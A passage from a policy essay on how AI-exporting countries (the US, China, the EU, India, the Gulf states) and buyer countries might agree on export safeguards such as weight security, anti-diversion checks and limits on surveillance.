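China also gains from being the supplier that sets fewer conditions. In the earlier example with three bidders, joining the agreement cuts the outsider's chance of winning from 60 per cent to a third, which costs it an average of about $267 for each $1,000 contract it bids on. Chinese camera companies are in roughly the outsider's position in many countries.

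Other suppliers could offer China a concession in return for joining, but the obvious one, looser American chip controls, would be hard for the United States to make. Roytburg reports that this was among Xi's main requests in September. The United States would be giving up its strictest export rule to obtain safeguards in other countries. China is also unlikely to help enforce American conditions against diversion, because their main purpose is to keep chips from Chinese companies.

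### What China might accept

Both governments have reason to fear that a terrorist group could use an exported model to design a pathogen, or that a criminal gang could steal a model's weights. They cooperated against a similar danger in 2004, when both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help such groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

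Chinese officials also warn about losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards officials revised in 2025, treats loss of control as a serious risk, and Xi said in Washington that AI development should always be "under human control". These warnings make a shared rule easier to justify in Beijing. But they don't commit China to anything, so they are weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

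China's own export rules are stronger evidence. Its ban on exporting civilian drones for military purposes already limits what buyers may do with them. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to re-export some goods containing Chinese rare earths, although it suspended these rules a month later during a trade truce. China evidently does not object in principle to conditions that follow goods across borders.

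In 2020 China joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires exporting countries to assess whether weapons could be used in serious abuses of human rights, and to refuse the sale if the risk is overriding. Each government makes its own assessment and nobody inspects the buyer, which probably made the treaty easier for China to accept. An AI agreement with China might therefore be open to every country, avoid singling out Chinese companies, and have each government check its own exporters.

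Suppliers could agree, for example, to screen large cloud customers against United Nations sanctions lists, to protect the weights of their most capable closed models, and to warn one another when somebody steals them. The agreement would almost certainly not require a judge's order for face searches or cover most open-weight models. Chinese and American developers could still promise to test whether open-weight models could help someone build biological weapons before releasing them, but each side would have to trust the other's results.

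### What the United States would want

President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". His government also runs a programme that helps American companies compete with China for AI sales. A supplier agreement would require officials to withdraw that support from an American company that dropped a safety condition.

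The administration objects more to global bodies than to rules for other suppliers. If Japan, South Korea and the Emirates demanded the same checks on chips as the United States, American exporters would lose less by requiring them. The administration has also been willing to deal with China directly on incidents and military AI. It might therefore accept conditions against diversion and theft that it had written with its allies, and a separate understanding with China about terrorists. It would be much less likely to accept a new organisation that could criticise American sales.

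Some American companies want more than this. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's promises. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports. Both companies sell closed models and can afford extensive testing, so strict common tests would also be harder on their smaller rivals.

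### The Gulf states, India and Europe

The Emirates and Qatar depend on American chips, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration. They would probably accept common security conditions, because they already have to meet American ones. Limits on surveillance would be harder for the Emirates to accept, because their companies sell policing and smart-city systems abroad. The Emirates also belong to BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India, and have little to gain from an agreement that forces them to choose between Washington and Beijing.

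India has been both a target and a member of supplier groups. Its 1974 nuclear test led exporters to form the nuclear group to restrict sales to countries like India, and China has blocked India's entry to that group. But between 2016 and 2018 India joined the groups for missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological goods. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes worries in India, before the country joined Pax Silica, that it had missed a chance to shape semiconductor supply chains. India would therefore probably want to help found an AI agreement rather than join one later. But it also likes to speak for developing countries, and the public platforms it exports leave safeguards to the importing government.

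The European Union is the most likely to support limits on use. Since 2021 its export rules have let governments require a licence for surveillance tools that are not on any control list if the buyer might use them for repression. But its AI Act covers only AI sold or used in the Union, so a European company can still export a system that the Act bans at home. If other suppliers accepted common limits, the EU could close this gap without losing sales to them.

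Europeans are wary of rules that leave too much to American discretion. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that member states objected to the San Francisco Declaration's vague definitions and to risks to their regulatory autonomy. According to 凤凰网, member states did not authorise the European Commission to negotiate until four days before the ceremony, and the Commission could not get permission to sign in time. A narrow rule, such as requiring a judge's order for every face search, would answer the complaint about vagueness better than a promise to protect "sensitive technologies".

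### What buyers say

Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. Brazil's President Lula complained at the United Nations in 2024 that a few companies in even fewer countries were gaining control of AI. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported systems reflect the values of the companies that make them and hold back African products.

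Buyers with these worries could see a supplier agreement as a cartel. That charge was fairer for export credit, where participants agreed to limit cheap loans, than it would be for an agreement on safety conditions, which leaves suppliers free to compete on price. But buyers would still pay for some of the checks, and small buyers would pay proportionately more. A $500,000 security audit would add 0.05 per cent to the price of a $1 billion data centre and 5 per cent to that of a $10 million one. Richer participants could pay for audits in the poorest countries, which would cost them little.

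The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. A supplier that can suspend a police system over missing court orders can also suspend a tax service during a trade dispute. As part of the agreement, suppliers could promise to suspend a service only for a listed breach, and only after written notice and a hearing before someone the buyer helped choose. Buyers now get this protection only if they negotiate it themselves, so the agreement would give them something a rival's looser contract might not. But the promise would give buyers little protection if the supplier's government could override it by calling any dispute a matter of national security.

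People in buying countries may also distrust the wider projects that bring the safety conditions. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica over a proposed technology hub of about 16 square kilometres. The protests were about the hub rather than safety conditions, but a government facing them would find it harder to admit American inspectors.

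Other buyers have joined American initiatives willingly. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama among the countries that signed the original Pax Silica declaration in 2026. According to ITIF (2026), the declaration had 25 signatories by August, while 35 countries had signed a separate American statement about expanding access to AI. The difference may mean that buyers want access more than security commitments, but the United States may also have invited more countries to sign the second text. At least one buyer has adopted a condition against diversion as its own law: in July 2025 Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

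Citizens of buyer countries often want stricter limits than their governments do. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023), by Tony Roberts and colleagues in the African Digital Rights Network, estimated that five African governments together spent more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology from companies in China, Europe, Israel and the United States. It described the trade as a threat to the rights of the people under surveillance. In Brazil, campaigners have demanded a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. A negotiator who consulted only governments would hear that buyers oppose limits on surveillance and would miss these groups' views.

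### Letting buyers set the conditions

Buyers could also require safeguards themselves. If the government in the opening example wrote the judge's order into its tender and disqualified any bid without it, dropping the rule would cut Supplier B's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero instead of raising it to 75. The buyer could do this without China's signature or a secretariat, and nobody could call the result a suppliers' cartel.

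Buyer countries already have some of the tools to set their own conditions. Chile's public procurement agency has standard bidding terms for AI projects that include privacy and transparency requirements. The European Commission has supported model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Courts can also impose conditions. In 2021 Kenya's High Court stopped the roll-out of a national digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. A requirement like that applies to any supplier, whether Chinese or American.

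Governments could go further and buy together. The Pan American Health Organization has pooled vaccine orders for Latin American and Caribbean countries since 1979. It buys only vaccines that meet international quality standards, so manufacturers must meet those standards to sell to this large market. A group of African or Southeast Asian governments could order a shared AI service for tax questions and require tests in local languages, incident reports and a right to inspect the data centre. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, which could attach the same requirements to its funding.

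Pooled orders work less well when there are few sellers. In 2021 African governments jointly ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine, but deliveries began only in August, months after rich countries had started vaccinating. Buyers of the most advanced chips would be in a similar position, because they need the suppliers more than the suppliers need them. They would have more bargaining power when buying models and applications, where Chinese, American and other companies compete.

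Buyers can undercut one another too. Neighbouring countries that both want a billion-dollar data centre may offer its owner weaker security rules, just as they might offer lower taxes. Common standards would prevent this only if most likely hosts adopted them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has published a regional guide to AI governance, but it is voluntary.

Above all, buyers set only the conditions they want, and an interior minister who plans to track protesters will not ask for a condition that requires a judge's order. Parliaments, courts and development banks can sometimes force the minister to include one. Where those institutions are weak, only suppliers could insist on it.

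### Three possible memberships

| Members | Conditions they could agree on | Who could still undercut them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its partners | Chip location and data-centre security | China, especially in cameras and models | China and many buyers would see a hostile bloc |
| The United States and China alone | Screening for terrorists, protection of weights, incident notices | Companies from Europe, Israel and the Gulf | Distrust, and no voice for buyers |
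| Suppliers together with buyers | Testing, security, and limits on cutting off service | Any supplier that stays out | Slow talks, and governments that want surveillance |

An agreement among American partners would work best for advanced chips, and it could start soonest because many of its likely members already meet in Pax Silica. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes that initiative as a coalition to compete with China. Gizmodo reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, has said its members could "basically block" China's Belt and Road Initiative, which lends to many AI buyers for infrastructure. China would have little reason to join a safety agreement later if the same group ran it, and buyers that borrow from China might avoid it.

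An agreement between the United States and China alone would restrain the two main rivals without waiting for dozens of other governments to join. But it could not cover much, because companies from other countries also sell spyware and police software. Buyers would suspect the two powers of dividing the market between them, and either government could abandon the agreement when relations worsened, as they often have.

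Including buyers would make the terms more legitimate and easier to enforce, since inspectors need a host government's permission. Rivals can begin such a bargain, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they submitted identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then obtained stronger promises on disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology, and accepted inspections as part of the bargain.

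A similar bargain on AI would offer buyers reliable access to chips and models in return for secure data centres, common tests and incident reports. The United States would have to promise access that it now grants case by case, and China would have to accept outside checks on what it sells. Even then, the requirement for a judge's order before a face search would be hard to include, because the governments that most want to search without one would be helping to write the rules.
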